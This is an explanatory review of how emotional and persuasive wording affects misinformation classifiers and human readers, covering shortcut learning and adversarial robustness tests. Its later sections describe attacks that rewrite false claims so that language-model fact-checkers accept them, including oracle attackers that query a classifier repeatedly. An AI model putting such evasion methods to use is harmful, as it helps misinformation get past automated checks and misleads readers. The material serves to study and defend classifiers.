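# How emotional and persuasive wording affects misinformation classifiers and human readers

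## Misinformation classifiers and the wording of a claim

A misinformation classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, for example as true or false, or as reliable or misleading. The text may be a sentence, a social media post or a whole news article. Researchers build these programs largely because human fact-checking is slow. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* that a fact-check usually arrives after a claim has spread, and deals with one claim at a time.

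The same false claim can be written in different tones. "The flu vaccine contains a tracking microchip" is flat, while "Disgusting: the flu vaccine contains a sinister tracking microchip!" is emotionally loaded. Both are false for the same reason, so a person or program that knows what goes into a flu vaccine should reject them with equal confidence.

It is less obvious how much a reader who doesn't know whether the claim is true should rely on its wording. Suppose false posts use this sort of language twice as often as true posts. By Bayes' rule, the loaded wording then doubles the odds that the claim is false, so a reader who started at 50% should move to about 67%. Tone is real but weak evidence for that reader, and the two-to-one ratio may not hold on another topic or website. Once the reader has looked up the ingredients, the tone adds almost nothing. How much wording should matter therefore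 depends on what other evidence is available, which varies a lot between the main designs of classifier.

### Three designs

A claim-only classifier judges whether a text is true without using outside evidence. A fine-tuned one starts as a language model already trained on a large amount of general text, and its developers train it further on labelled examples. For each example, the training procedure compares the model's output, a probability that the text is true, with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The finished classifier labels a text true if the probability passes a cutoff, usually one half.

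In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) built a misinformation classifier from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. On FEVER, a collection of short claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, it got 81.4% of the test claims right without any evidence. On FEVEROUS, where the claims are longer, it got 64.1%, compared with 53% for answering "true" every time. Some of the FEVER score presumably comes from facts the model learned in its general training, and some from patterns of wording that correlate with the labels.

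No program can judge every claim from its text alone. For *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) had eight human experts and an AI annotator review claims from 29 collections. Each of the nine judged that at least half of the claims could not be assessed without retrieving evidence. Some could not be checked even with a web search. For example, nobody can check whether "the senator" said the earth is flat without knowing which senator. Thibault and colleagues warn that comparing claim-only methods on such material may only show which method best exploits shortcut cues, which are features that correlate with the label in the training data but do not make a claim true or false.

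An evidence-based fact-checking system first searches a store of documents, using the claim as the query. One common search method, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the claim. Another kind of method converts the claim and the documents into lists of numbers and picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the claim's. A second program then gives a verdict based on the claim and the retrieved passages. When Leite and colleagues supplied the correct passages directly, RoBERTa's accuracy rose to 94.3% on FEVER and 89.4% on FEVEROUS. A working system has to find the passages itself, so loaded or vague wording can both worsen the search and bias the verdict.

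A zero-shot model is a general-purpose language model asked for a verdict without any training on the task, so what it knows about a claim comes from its general training. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model whose training data stopped in October 2023, to rate the believability of 280 claims about later events on a scale from 1 to 7. When its output indicated some general knowledge of the topic, it rated true claims 1.27 points higher than false ones. When its output indicated no factual basis, the difference was only 0.28, so tone could easily affect the rating.

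These designs can overlap. Thibault and colleagues ran GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with and without web search. Search raised its score on the LIAR-New dataset from 63.6% to 69.7% but lowered it on Check-COVID from 85.4% to 78.8%.

### Where the labels come from

*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) sorts existing collections of training data for misinformation classifiers by whether experts judged a single claim, a whole article, or a publisher. Judging single claims is the most precise method, but it is expensive, strips claims of their context, and leaves out opinion and speculation that nobody can verify. With publisher labels, experts rate an outlet on its record and every article inherits the rating. This produces huge collections cheaply, but it can label an accurate article unreliable because of where it appeared.

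How much wording helps a classifier depends heavily on where the labels come from. If the label comes from a fact-checker's verdict on the microchip claim, the flat and loaded versions are both labelled false, so tone doesn't help a classifier label that pair. If the label comes from the publisher, the classifier can do well by recognising an outlet's house style, without using any information about whether the claim is true. Verhoeven and colleagues describe this as a modelling shortcut, and it gets worse when a collection has few publishers. Many collections also take their false items from fact-checkers and add true items from a few mainstream outlets, so the two groups differ in style regardless of the facts.

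Verhoeven and colleagues nevertheless chose publisher labels for their own benchmark, arguing that its size and variety make up for the noise in the labels when the aim is to test how well a classifier handles unfamiliar material. That seems reasonable for their purpose, but it would not be for a study of tone.

### Four things called "emotion"

Research on emotion and misinformation runs together several things that can move in opposite directions.

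Emotional language is wording or punctuation that conveys emotion, such as "disgusting", "sinister" or an exclamation mark. A text can have an emotional topic without emotional language, as a report of a school bus crash is upsetting even when plainly worded. The reader's mood is how they felt before seeing the text, and their reaction is how the text makes them feel.

Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, argue that earlier work on emotional language compared headlines that differed in both claim and tone, so it couldn't show which difference caused the effect. They wrote high-emotion and low-emotion versions of the same claim. This doesn't fully separate tone from content, because, as they concede, adding emotional words changes a claim a little. For example, "sinister" adds an accusation about motive to the microchip sentence. They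 also checked their wording partly by asking people how each version made them feel, which measures readers' reactions rather than the wording itself.

A reader's mood, a claim's wording and the reader's reaction to the claim are linked to people's judgments in different ways. Phillips and colleagues found that people in a more negative mood believed false claims more, while negative wording made people believe them less. Mood studies rely on self-reports. In one survey described for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers asked over 400 people how strongly they were feeling each of 20 emotions. Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2022), in *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, found that people were worse at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines provoked more emotion overall, though anger was associated with being better at it.

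A classifier such as RoBERTa receives only the text of a claim, which conveys its wording and topic but not the reader's emotional state. A finding about anxious readers therefore has no direct counterpart for the classifier.

### The list of persuasion techniques

Much persuasion is not emotional. Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026), in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, define persuasion techniques as rhetorical, linguistic or stylistic elements of a message that are meant to influence agreement independently of its factual content. Most of this research draws on a list of 23 techniques in six groups from *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023), the guidelines that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published for annotating news articles. The table gives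 one technique from each group, with sample wording from the guidelines, except in the last row, where it comes from the climate statements that Bruns and colleagues wrote.

| Group | What the writer does | One technique | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Goes after the person and leaves the argument alone | Guilt by association | "Do you know who else was doing that? Hitler!" |
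| Justification | Props up a statement with an appeal to authority, popularity, values or fear | Appeal to authority | "If Napoleon said so it must be true then." |
| Simplification | Shrinks the causes, consequences or choices | False dilemma | "Either we raise new taxes, or the roads will become unusable." |
| Distraction | Moves attention to another subject | Whataboutism | Answering criticism of a country's human rights record by raising slavery in the United States |
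| Call | Urges the reader to act or think a certain way, without arguing | Conversation killer | "That's just your opinion." |
| Manipulative wording | Uses loaded, vague or exaggerated language | Loaded language | "It is foolish to…" |

Loaded language is the persuasion technique closest to emotional language. The same group also includes obfuscation (deliberately vague wording) and repetition, which need not be emotional. A statement can use a persuasion technique and still be true. Under the guidelines, appeals to valid and bogus authorities get the same label, so "climate scientists confirm that the planet is warming" can be labelled as persuasion.

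The *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy* for a later shared task on Slavic languages adds false equivalence and appeal to pity to the list, and *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) uses the resulting 25 techniques in the same six groups. Guo and colleagues made their own list of 48 strategies in 13 groups from 214,646 fact-checked claims. Appeals to authority and emotional appeals each appeared in about 65% of those claims. Without the matching figure for ordinary true statements, we can't tell how much an emotional appeal should raise suspicion.

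### Accuracy, F1 and truth discernment

Accuracy is the share of items that get the right label. A useless program can still have high accuracy. If 100 posts out of 1,000 are false, a program that labels every post true is 90% accurate but detects none of the false ones.

The F1 score is harder to fool in this way. It combines precision, the share of flagged posts that really are false, with recall, the share of false posts that the program flags:

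F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a classifier flags 80 of the 1,000 posts and 60 of those are false. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67, although its accuracy is 94%. With several labels, macro F1 averages the scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones, while micro F1 pools all the decisions. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) includes a program that detects the 23 persuasion techniques with a macro F1 of 23.7 out of 100 and a micro F1 of 41.8. Both scores are low, and the gap between them suggests that the program detects common techniques better than rare ones. If such a detector is used to measure persuasion in a large collection, its errors will affect the results.

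Accuracy and F1 don't show how a classifier reached its answers. Thibault and colleagues found that nearly all the posts mentioning politicians in TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets, were labeled "false", so a classifier could score well on it by checking for politicians' names.

Human readers usually give ratings, not labels, so the common measure for them is truth discernment, which is average belief in true items minus average belief in false items. Guo and colleagues use it for both people and language models. GPT-4o-mini rated true claims 4.03 on average and false ones 3.25, a gap of 0.77 before rounding. They also report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. The AUC is a useful check because the gap can grow simply when a rater uses more of the scale. This happened in their tests. Teaching GPT-4o-mini about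 persuasion strategies widened its gap to 1.61, and adding a reminder that persuasion does not prove falsehood widened it to 2.06, but the AUC was about the same in both cases.

### Suspicion is not discernment

Suppose the example also includes a true claim, that most flu vaccines are grown in chicken eggs. A reader rates the eggs claim 5 out of 7 and the microchip claim 3. After a warning about manipulation, the reader rates them 4 and 2. In a study that measured only belief in false claims, the warning would appear to work, but the gap between the ratings is still 2, so the reader is no better at telling the true claim from the false one.

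Teaching a model about persuasion strategies can even make it worse at separating true claims from false ones. Guo and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the same lesson without the reminder. Its ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 while its ratings of false claims did not fall, so the gap between them halved from 0.88 to 0.44. Bruns and colleagues found something similar in people. In their experiment with 5,121 Europeans, persuasion techniques lowered agreement with climate statements overall, mostly because people agreed less with the true ones.

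People tend to be sceptical of news to begin with. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, and they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations.

Whether extra suspicion helps readers depends on how much of what they read is false. Phillips and colleagues found that emotional language reduced belief in false headlines about 2.5 times as much as in true ones, in a test where half the headlines were true. Suppose it makes a reader reject ten more of every hundred false items and four more of every hundred true ones. With 500 of each, the reader avoids 50 mistakes and makes 20 new ones. With 950 true items and 50 false, the reader avoids 5 and makes 38 new ones. Phillips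 and colleagues say that emotional language may hurt discernment when most of the news people read is true. Strictly, overall accuracy would fall, but the gap between average ratings of true and false headlines would not, because it does not depend on the mix.

### What it means for wording to "affect" a verdict

Wording can affect a classifier by changing its verdicts, and the changes can make those verdicts better or worse. If a classifier flags the false microchip claim in flat wording but passes the loaded version, the loaded wording has made its verdict worse. If it passes the flat version and flags the loaded one, the loaded wording has improved its verdict on that item. But the same classifier may also flag "Revolting: most flu vaccines are grown in chicken eggs!", which is true, and this would suggest that it flags strong language whether or not the claim is true. Careful rewriting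 tests therefore count the false items that pass separately from the true items that are rejected. The readers in Phillips and colleagues' study were affected in that their belief changed, but they were also better at telling true from false on a balanced set of headlines.

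## Why classifiers come to rely on emotional and persuasive language

When a classifier flags a true claim because of its strong language, the cause is usually its training data. A claim-only classifier learns to use whatever separates the "true" training examples from the "false" ones, including tone if it differs between them. So it matters how much more emotional false news is than true news. Researchers have measured this on quite different collections of text, and their results don't agree well.

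### Is false news more emotional?

Misinformation is usually more emotional than reliable news, but the size of the difference depends on the dataset. In a post for the London School of Economics, Carlos Carrasco-Farré described a 2022 study of more than 92,000 articles that compared reliable news with clickbait, conspiracy theories, fake news, hate speech, junk science and rumours. The study measured emotion using sentiment analysis and appeals to moral values, according to the World Economic Forum's *How to spot fake news on your social networks* (2022). The Shift News, a Maltese news site, reported that misinformation was 3% easier to read, 15% less varied in vocabulary and ten times more reliant on negative sentiment. The tenfold figure is a ratio, so the absolute difference could be small if the average sentiment of reliable news is close to neutral.

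Health misinformation shows a similar pattern. A 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites a systematic review in which 14 of 15 studies found that misinformation used emotional argument more than factual information did. It also cites a study of over 125,000 Twitter stories in which false stories drew more surprise, fear and disgust than true ones. The Twitter study measured readers' reactions, though, and a classifier processes only the wording.

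Many of these studies measure emotion by counting words. The software counts how many words in a text appear on a list, such as a list of anger words, and divides by the total number of words, as Haupt, Chiu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Detecting nuance in conspiracy discourse*. This method takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it ignores context. *Linguistic patterns in pandemic-related content* (Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao, 2025) used a list of only eight words, including "emergency", "panic" and "warning". The sentence "There is no emergency and no reason to panic" would score 22% on that list, which is very high for a sentence meant to calm people.

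Using that list, Sikosana and colleagues found that 7,588 false COVID-19 narratives used fear-related and persuasive words more than twice as often as general COVID-19 posts or posts about the 2022 monkeypox outbreak. The false narratives also contained few exclamation marks and were harder to read, whereas Carrasco-Farré found misinformation easier to read. The study compares false claims with ordinary talk about disease, since neither comparison set consists of verified true statements. *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics* (Francis, 2024) describes earlier results on fake news as conflicting and examines how its style varies across five news topics.

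Topic is one obvious reason for the conflict. Haupt and colleagues point out that people discussing a pandemic use more words like "death" and "tragedy" than people discussing gardening, so a post in which 5% of the words relate to death might be typical for a pandemic and extreme for gardening. They therefore compared tweets that blamed COVID-19 on 5G wireless technology with tweets that corrected the theory. The conspiracy tweets were more combative and expressed more negative emotion. This is better evidence than a comparison across topics, but people writing corrections may be trying to sound calm, so their tweets may not represent true statements in general.

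The emotional difference between false and true stories can also grow over time. Kauk, Humprecht and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of online social data*, studied about two million tweets on 366 fact-checked stories. Tweets on the false stories expressed more disgust and anger, and they grew more negative over time while those on true stories did not. A classifier trained on the early tweets would have learned a weaker link between negativity and falsehood than the one in the later tweets. Schlicht (2025), in *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation*, analysed statements from 2010 to 2024 on the American fact-checking site PolitiFact because the linguistic features that algorithms use to estimate accuracy can change over time.

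### Evidence against a simple link

The main reason to doubt that emotion distinguishes unreliable news from reliable news comes from *Yesterday's News*, whose benchmark contains 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, dated 2017 to 2022. Verhoeven and colleagues used a language model to label articles with one of eight basic emotions or "neutral". They then calculated how much more often each emotion appeared with each class of publisher than it would if the two were unrelated.

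Verhoeven and colleagues found emotional language in both reliable and unreliable outlets, and its use was more closely related to an outlet's political bias than to its reliability. Anger, disgust and sadness were common everywhere, especially in biased and less reliable outlets. Neutral writing was prominent mainly in reliable centrist outlets. A partisan newspaper with a good factual record can therefore be closer in emotional tone to an unreliable outlet than to a news agency. The researchers concluded that emotion correlates somewhat with reliability, but too weakly to be a shortcut for judging it.

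Labeling articles by publisher probably understates the difference in tone between misinformation and credible news, because unreliable outlets also publish ordinary news. When Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles by hand, drawn from all classes of publisher, they judged only 30 non-credible, and 26 of those came from questionable or conspiracy outlets. Datasets built from fact-checks probably exaggerate the difference, because fact-checkers pick claims that are popular and clearly wrong, which may well be more lurid than the average falsehood. Much of the data is also getting old. Verhoeven and colleagues note that their articles probably miss misinformation written by language models, which may have a different tone.

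A classifier can use emotion as a shortcut even if it could not succeed with emotion alone. It can combine emotion with many other cues, and emotion can still decide close cases.

### How training turns a correlation into a rule

Suppose a training collection has 1,000 items, half of them false, and loaded language appears in 60% of the false items and 20% of the true ones. Then 300 false items and 100 true items contain loaded language, so an item with loaded language has a 75% chance of being false. Of the 600 neutral items, 200 are false, so a neutral item has a 33% chance of being false.

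Now take the simplest possible classifier, one that sees only whether an item is loaded (x = 1) or neutral (x = 0) and calculates

P(false) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + wx))

where b and w are numbers that training adjusts. The usual training procedure penalises each wrong or hesitant answer by −ln(p), where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A classifier that answers 50% every time has an average penalty of 0.69. The lowest possible average is 0.61, which the classifier reaches when b = −0.69 and w = 1.79. At those values it gives exactly 33% for neutral items and 75% for loaded ones. Training moves b and w towards them because that lowers the penalty, and nothing in the calculation depends on whether loaded language makes a claim false.

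Relying on emotional and persuasive language is a form of shortcut learning in which the classifier uses tone as a cue. A model like RoBERTa has millions of parameters and no single one for tone, but the same kind of penalty for prediction errors drives its training as in a simpler classifier that has one.

The shortcut matters most when the classifier has little else to go on. Suppose that, apart from tone, the other patterns in a claim favour "true" by 2 to 1. Neutral wording doubles those odds, since 80% of true items and 40% of false ones are neutral. The classifier gives the claim an 80% chance of being true. Loaded wording divides the odds by three, giving 2 to 3, so the chance of truth falls to 40% and the classifier flags the very same claim. If the other patterns had favoured "true" by 20 to 1, the loaded version would still have passed easily, at 87%. (The sums assume that tone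 and the other patterns are independent, which is rarely quite right.)

Haupt and colleagues cite a related finding by Yin and Zubiaga that detectors of abusive language can rely too heavily on slurs and profanity. These detectors miss abuse that contains no swear words and flag teasing between friends.

### What happens when the pattern changes

A classifier that flags every item with loaded wording gets 70% of the training collection right. The table shows how the same rule performs on three other sets of 1,000 items.

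| Material | Loaded false items | Loaded true items | Chance that a loaded item is false | Chance that a neutral item is false | Accuracy of flagging loaded items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training collection | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 75% | 33% | 70% |
| All false items rewritten neutrally | 0 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0% | 56% | 40% |
| Crisis, with 60% of true news emotional too | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
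| Feed with 5% false items | 30 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 14% | 3% | 79% |

If someone rewrites the false items in neutral language, without making their claims any more plausible, a rule that flags emotional wording does worse than chance. Every item it flags is true, and it misses every false one.

In the crisis, tone carries no information, and the number of true items flagged rises from 100 to 300. Real crises can come fairly close to this. Farhoudinia (2023), in *Analyzing Effects of Emotions on Fake News Detection*, scored COVID-19 tweets with a word list covering eight emotions. Fear was the leading emotion in about 67% of the fake tweets but also, unsurprisingly in a pandemic, in about 51% of the real ones. About 48% of all the tweets were fake, and learning that a tweet was mainly fearful would have raised the estimated chance that it was fake only to 55%. The difference in average fear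 scores was highly statistically significant, but this mostly means that it was unlikely to be due to chance, not that it was large.

In the feed with 5% false items, loaded language is still three times as common in false items as in true ones, so the cue is as good as before. But the feed has far more true items that can be wrongly flagged, and 190 of the 220 flagged items are true. Accuracy still rises to 79%, because the rule passes most of the true items, which make up nearly the whole feed. A developer who knew the real share of false items could correct the probabilities, but a loaded item would then have only a 14% chance of being false, and the classifier would flag nothing. In the crisis, this correction would not help, because loaded language no longer distinguishes false items from true ones.

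### Giving a classifier emotion scores on purpose

Some researchers treat tone as a useful signal and give it directly to the classifier. Farhoudinia trained several classifiers on 80% of the COVID-19 tweets and tested them on the other 20%, with and without the emotion scores.

| Program | Accuracy without emotion scores | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, a language model from 2018 | 96.1% | 97.2% |
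| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 79% | 81% |
| Support vector machine, which looks for the best dividing line between the classes | 71% | 76% |
| Naive Bayes, which multiplies the evidence from each feature | 66% | 49% |

Most of the gains from adding emotion scores are small. The scores come from the words of the tweet, which BERT already receives, so they can only make existing information easier to use. A classifier without the scores can still pick up emotion from the words. Farhoudinia attributes the collapse of Naive Bayes to its assumption that features are independent, which fails here because a tweet's words determine its emotion scores. The program in effect counts the same evidence more than once.

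The random forest result is uncertain. When Farhoudinia removed joy and sadness, the two emotions that did not differ significantly between fake and real tweets, accuracy fell from 81% to 78%. Farhoudinia took this to mean that these two emotions help in combination with the others. But the program was 79% accurate with no emotion scores, so differences of two or three points may just be noise.

Kamali, Romain and colleagues (2024), in *Using Persuasive Writing Strategies to Explain and Detect Health Misinformation*, used persuasion labels instead. They collected 242 health articles, and communication experts marked which sentences used strategies such as fear, exaggeration or claims to authority. The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa on 193 articles and tested it on the other 49. They also tested GPT-4 without fine-tuning. The scores below are macro F1, and always choosing the more common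 label would score 0.402.

| Input | RoBERTa | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and article | 0.799 | 0.904 |
| Claim, article and the experts' labels | 0.845 | 0.933 |
| Claim, article and labels predicted by a program | 0.721 to 0.749 | 0.901 |
| The experts' labels alone | 0.872 | not reported |

The experts' labels helped both models, but the program's labels made RoBERTa worse and did nothing for GPT-4. This is a practical problem because experts can't label every article on a social network. The test set also has only 49 articles, and GPT-4's gain from the experts' labels amounts to little more than one extra correct article.

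RoBERTa scored higher with the experts' labels alone than with the claim and the article. Some of that gain probably comes from labels that go beyond rhetorical devices, such as "source verified to be made up" and "evidence does not support conclusion". An expert who applies one of these has already done part of the fact-check, so the study can't show how much of the gain comes from persuasive style.

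Kamali and colleagues had more success when they asked GPT-4 to find the persuasion strategies itself and then judge the claim. It scored 0.922, against 0.904 without that step, even though it labelled the strategies poorly (average F1 0.429). They repeated this with an older OpenAI model on RAWFC, a collection of news claims with 200 test items and three possible verdicts. F1 rose from 48.5% with a direct question to 55.8%, slightly better than a rival method that could search the web. These models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

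In one example, GPT-4 correctly rejected a claim that the government was banning organic farming. Its explanation cited the article's fear and exaggeration, its distrust of government, and its call for readers to look at the legislation themselves, but cited nothing from the legislation. An article about a real ban could have all the same features, and by that reasoning GPT-4 should reject it too.

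### Why a better score doesn't mean a more robust classifier

Farhoudinia drew the training and test tweets from the same collection, and Kamali and colleagues did the same with their health articles. This is called a matched test, and it is a fair way to check that a classifier has learned something general about the collection rather than memorised examples. But a random split also preserves shortcuts in the data. If 60% of false items and 20% of true ones use loaded language in the training part, the proportions will be roughly the same in the test part.

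In the worked example, a classifier that uses only tone scores 70% on a matched test, and one that can't detect tone scores 50%. After someone rewrites the false items in neutral language, the first classifier scores 40% and the second still scores 50%. The matched test would have shown the same 20-point gain if the added feature had been solid evidence about the facts, so a developer can't tell from the gain alone which kind of feature they have added.

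There is evidence that this happens outside worked examples. Verhoeven and colleagues cite Kochkina and colleagues, who found that testing a classifier within one collection vastly overestimates its performance on other collections or periods, and Hoy and Koulouri, who found that classifiers did worse on unfamiliar collections even when the topic or period was the same. Verhoeven and colleagues' own classifier also lost accuracy on unfamiliar publishers. These results don't isolate the effect of tone, because new collections differ in many ways at once. Measuring that effect requires changing the wording while keeping the claim fixed.

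## How robustness to wording is tested

A classifier is robust to wording if its verdicts stay the same when the wording of a text changes but its truth does not. Researchers measure this with paired tests, in which the classifier judges two versions of the same item.

### A paired test step by step

Researchers start with items they already know to be true or false, such as fact-checked claims that the classifier was not trained on. They reword each item so that its label still applies, which is called a label-preserving rewrite. For example, the flat microchip claim might become the loaded one, and both are false. People then check at least a sample of the rewrites. Finally, the researchers run the classifier on each version separately and count how many verdicts change.

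The usual measure is the attack success rate, which Leite and colleagues calculate only over items that the classifier judged correctly at first:

attack success rate = (correct at first, wrong after rewriting) / (correct at first)

The evasion rate applies this formula only to the false items, giving the share of correctly flagged falsehoods that the classifier accepts as true after rewriting. The sabotage rate applies it only to the true items, giving the share of correctly accepted truths that the classifier rejects after rewriting.

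Suppose a test has 100 false and 100 true items.

| Items | Correct at first | Wrong after rewriting | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false | 90 | 18 | 20% evasion |
| 100 true | 90 | 9 | 10% sabotage |
| All 200 | 180 | 27 | 15% attack success |

Accuracy was 90% before rewriting. Afterwards the classifier still labels 72 false items and 81 true ones correctly, so accuracy is 153 out of 200, or 76.5%, assuming that the 20 items it got wrong at first stay wrong. If the classifier labels six of those items correctly after rewriting, accuracy is 79.5%, but the attack success rate is still 15% because the formula leaves out those six items. A study that reports only attack success can therefore make a classifier look worse than it is.

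In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) record each article's true label and the verdicts before and after rewriting. With two labels, there are eight combinations. Two are evasion and sabotage, and another two are errors that rewriting corrects.

Small tests also give imprecise evasion rates. With 18 evasions out of 90, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%, so a second classifier with a rate of 25% on a test of this size might be no less robust.

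### How hard the attacker tries

The same classifier can have a low or a very high evasion rate depending on how researchers choose the rewrites. Leite and colleagues define two attackers. The "blind" attacker applies a persuasion technique at random, with no knowledge of the classifier, and its score is the average over all the rewrites. The "oracle" attacker submits a set of rewrites of each claim to the classifier and keeps the one that moves the classifier's probability furthest towards the wrong answer.

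The oracle's success rate is the highest that any way of choosing from that set of rewrites could achieve. It also rises with the number of tries, since each extra rewrite can only add a chance of success. If each rewrite independently had a 20% chance of fooling the classifier, one try would succeed 20% of the time, five tries 67% and fifteen tries 96%. Real rewrites of one claim are not independent, and some claims may hold up under any wording, so the actual rate could rise more slowly. Even so, the same classifier can have a success rate of 20% or nearly 100%, depending on how many rewrites are tried.

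Picking the worst of many rewrites also picks out faulty ones. If 5% of rewrites accidentally change whether the claim is true, then with 15 rewrites per claim, about 54% of claims have at least one faulty rewrite. A good classifier changes its verdict on exactly those rewrites, so the oracle test selects them and counts them as successful attacks. Rewrites therefore need more careful checking in an oracle test than in a blind one, especially the selected ones.

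Attackers in these tests also differ in what they know. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) presents BODEGA, a benchmark in which the attacker knows the classifier's general design and training data but not its internal parameters. The attacker also gets a numerical score for every text submitted, with no limit on submissions. The researchers concede that this is generous to the attacker, because platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation. Someone who posts a false claim and sees only whether it stays up probably learns more than an attacker who gets no feedback, but less than one who gets scores.

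### From typos to fluent rewrites

The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) sorts attacks by whether they alter the claim or the evidence. Only attacks on the claim are relevant to wording. Cen (2026) writes in *AtomEval* that these attacks have moved from small changes to individual words and characters towards fluent rewrites by large language models.

Early tests on FEVER, a collection of Wikipedia claims, used hand-written rules to reword the claims. One rule might turn "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" into "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt". Both are false, because D'Antoni produced the film rather than directed it. Other rules added a negation and reversed the label. Thorne and Vlachos (2019) used such rules in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* and reduced the accuracy of some fact-checking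 systems by up to 29 percentage points.

A large drop in score may only mean that an attack's rewrites are ungrammatical or wrongly labelled. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues ran several attacks against six systems and checked about 100 claims from each attack by hand. They calculated each attack's "potency" by multiplying the share of valid claims by how far the systems' average score fell short of perfect.

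| Claims | Average shortfall | Valid claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| Unmodified test claims | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| Synonyms, then translation into another language and back | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |

The synonym attack looked like the strongest of the three before the correction, but afterward it scored lower than leaving the claims unchanged because two-thirds of its rewrites were invalid. The correction is rough because it does not show whether the systems failed on the valid or invalid rewrites. Counting only the valid rewrites would be more accurate, but someone would have to check every rewrite.

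*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a public competition whose organisers checked every submission. Teams built systems that check claims against Wikipedia, wrote claims to defeat one another's systems, and could then repair their own. A system earned credit when its label was right and it had found the right evidence. All eight systems scored lower on the attacks than on ordinary test claims. The system with the best ordinary score, 68.5%, scored 35.8% on the attacks. The most resilient system scored 37.3% on the attacks, although its ordinary score of 57.4% was the second lowest. One team submitted a repaired system, which raised its score on the attacks from 32.9% to 36.6%.

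Much of this drop had little to do with wording. Many of the attacks required date arithmetic or facts from several articles. The organisers also did not match the attacks with original claims, so an evasion rate can't be calculated from the results. One attack, however, paraphrased Wikipedia sentences using words borrowed from other texts. The systems labelled these paraphrases correctly 43% of the time on average, but no system ever gave both the correct label and the correct evidence. This suggests that unusual wording makes evidence harder for the systems to find, though the analysis included only nine paraphrases.

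BODEGA is closer to a paired test. Przybyła and colleagues tried eight attack methods on four classifiers across four tasks, with about 400 items per task. In one version of the test any changed verdict counted as a success. In the other, the attacker had to get a correctly flagged item past the classifier, so success there meant evasion. Each rewrite received a score between 0 and 1:

score = verdict changed (1 or 0) × similarity in meaning × similarity in characters

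A rewrite that changes the verdict and has similarities of 0.70 and 0.95 scores 0.67, while one that doesn't change the verdict scores zero.

The table shows results for BERT-ATTACK, which replaces individual words, in the version of the test where any changed verdict counted. The first two columns of results are averages over the four classifiers. For the last column, the researchers read the 20 rewrites in each task that scored highest against the weakest classifier.

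| Task | Verdicts changed | Average number of submissions per item | Rewrites with a large change of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting articles from hyperpartisan outlets | 90% | 910 | 1 of 20 |
| Spotting sentences with propaganda techniques | 72% | 76 | 0 of 20 |
| Checking Wikipedia claims against evidence | 83% | 153 | 5 of 20 |
| Spotting rumours in Twitter threads | 62% | 860 | 8 of 20 |

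Very small changes sometimes altered a classifier's verdict, as when replacing "homes" with "houses" in a sentence about hurricane damage changed the propaganda classifier's decision. Of the 80 rewrites that the researchers read across all four tasks, 82.5% kept the original meaning or nearly so. These were the highest-scoring rewrites, so the others may have kept it less well.

Only the Wikipedia task has labels for whether a claim is true. In the hyperpartisan task, for example, a changed verdict means that the classifier changed its prediction about the outlet. Even the Wikipedia result is hard to apply to claim wording because the attacker could edit the evidence as well as the claim. The researchers defend this on the grounds that people tamper with Wikipedia, but a system that fails after someone edits its evidence has a different weakness from one that fails after someone rewords a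 claim.

More accurate classifiers were not reliably more robust. On the Wikipedia task, Google's Gemma 7B had an F1 score of 0.97, against 0.94 for the older and much smaller BERT, but the best evasion attack scored 27% higher against Gemma. On hyperpartisan news, the best attack scored lower against Gemma (0.31) than against BERT (0.57). Both models are small by 2026 standards, so these results don't show how current large models would do.

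The 2024 CheckThat! competition used the BODEGA score and added a fifth task, COVID-19 misinformation. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* that six teams attacked three classifiers, including a RoBERTa model trained on earlier attacks to make it more robust. Some teams clearly outperformed the older methods.

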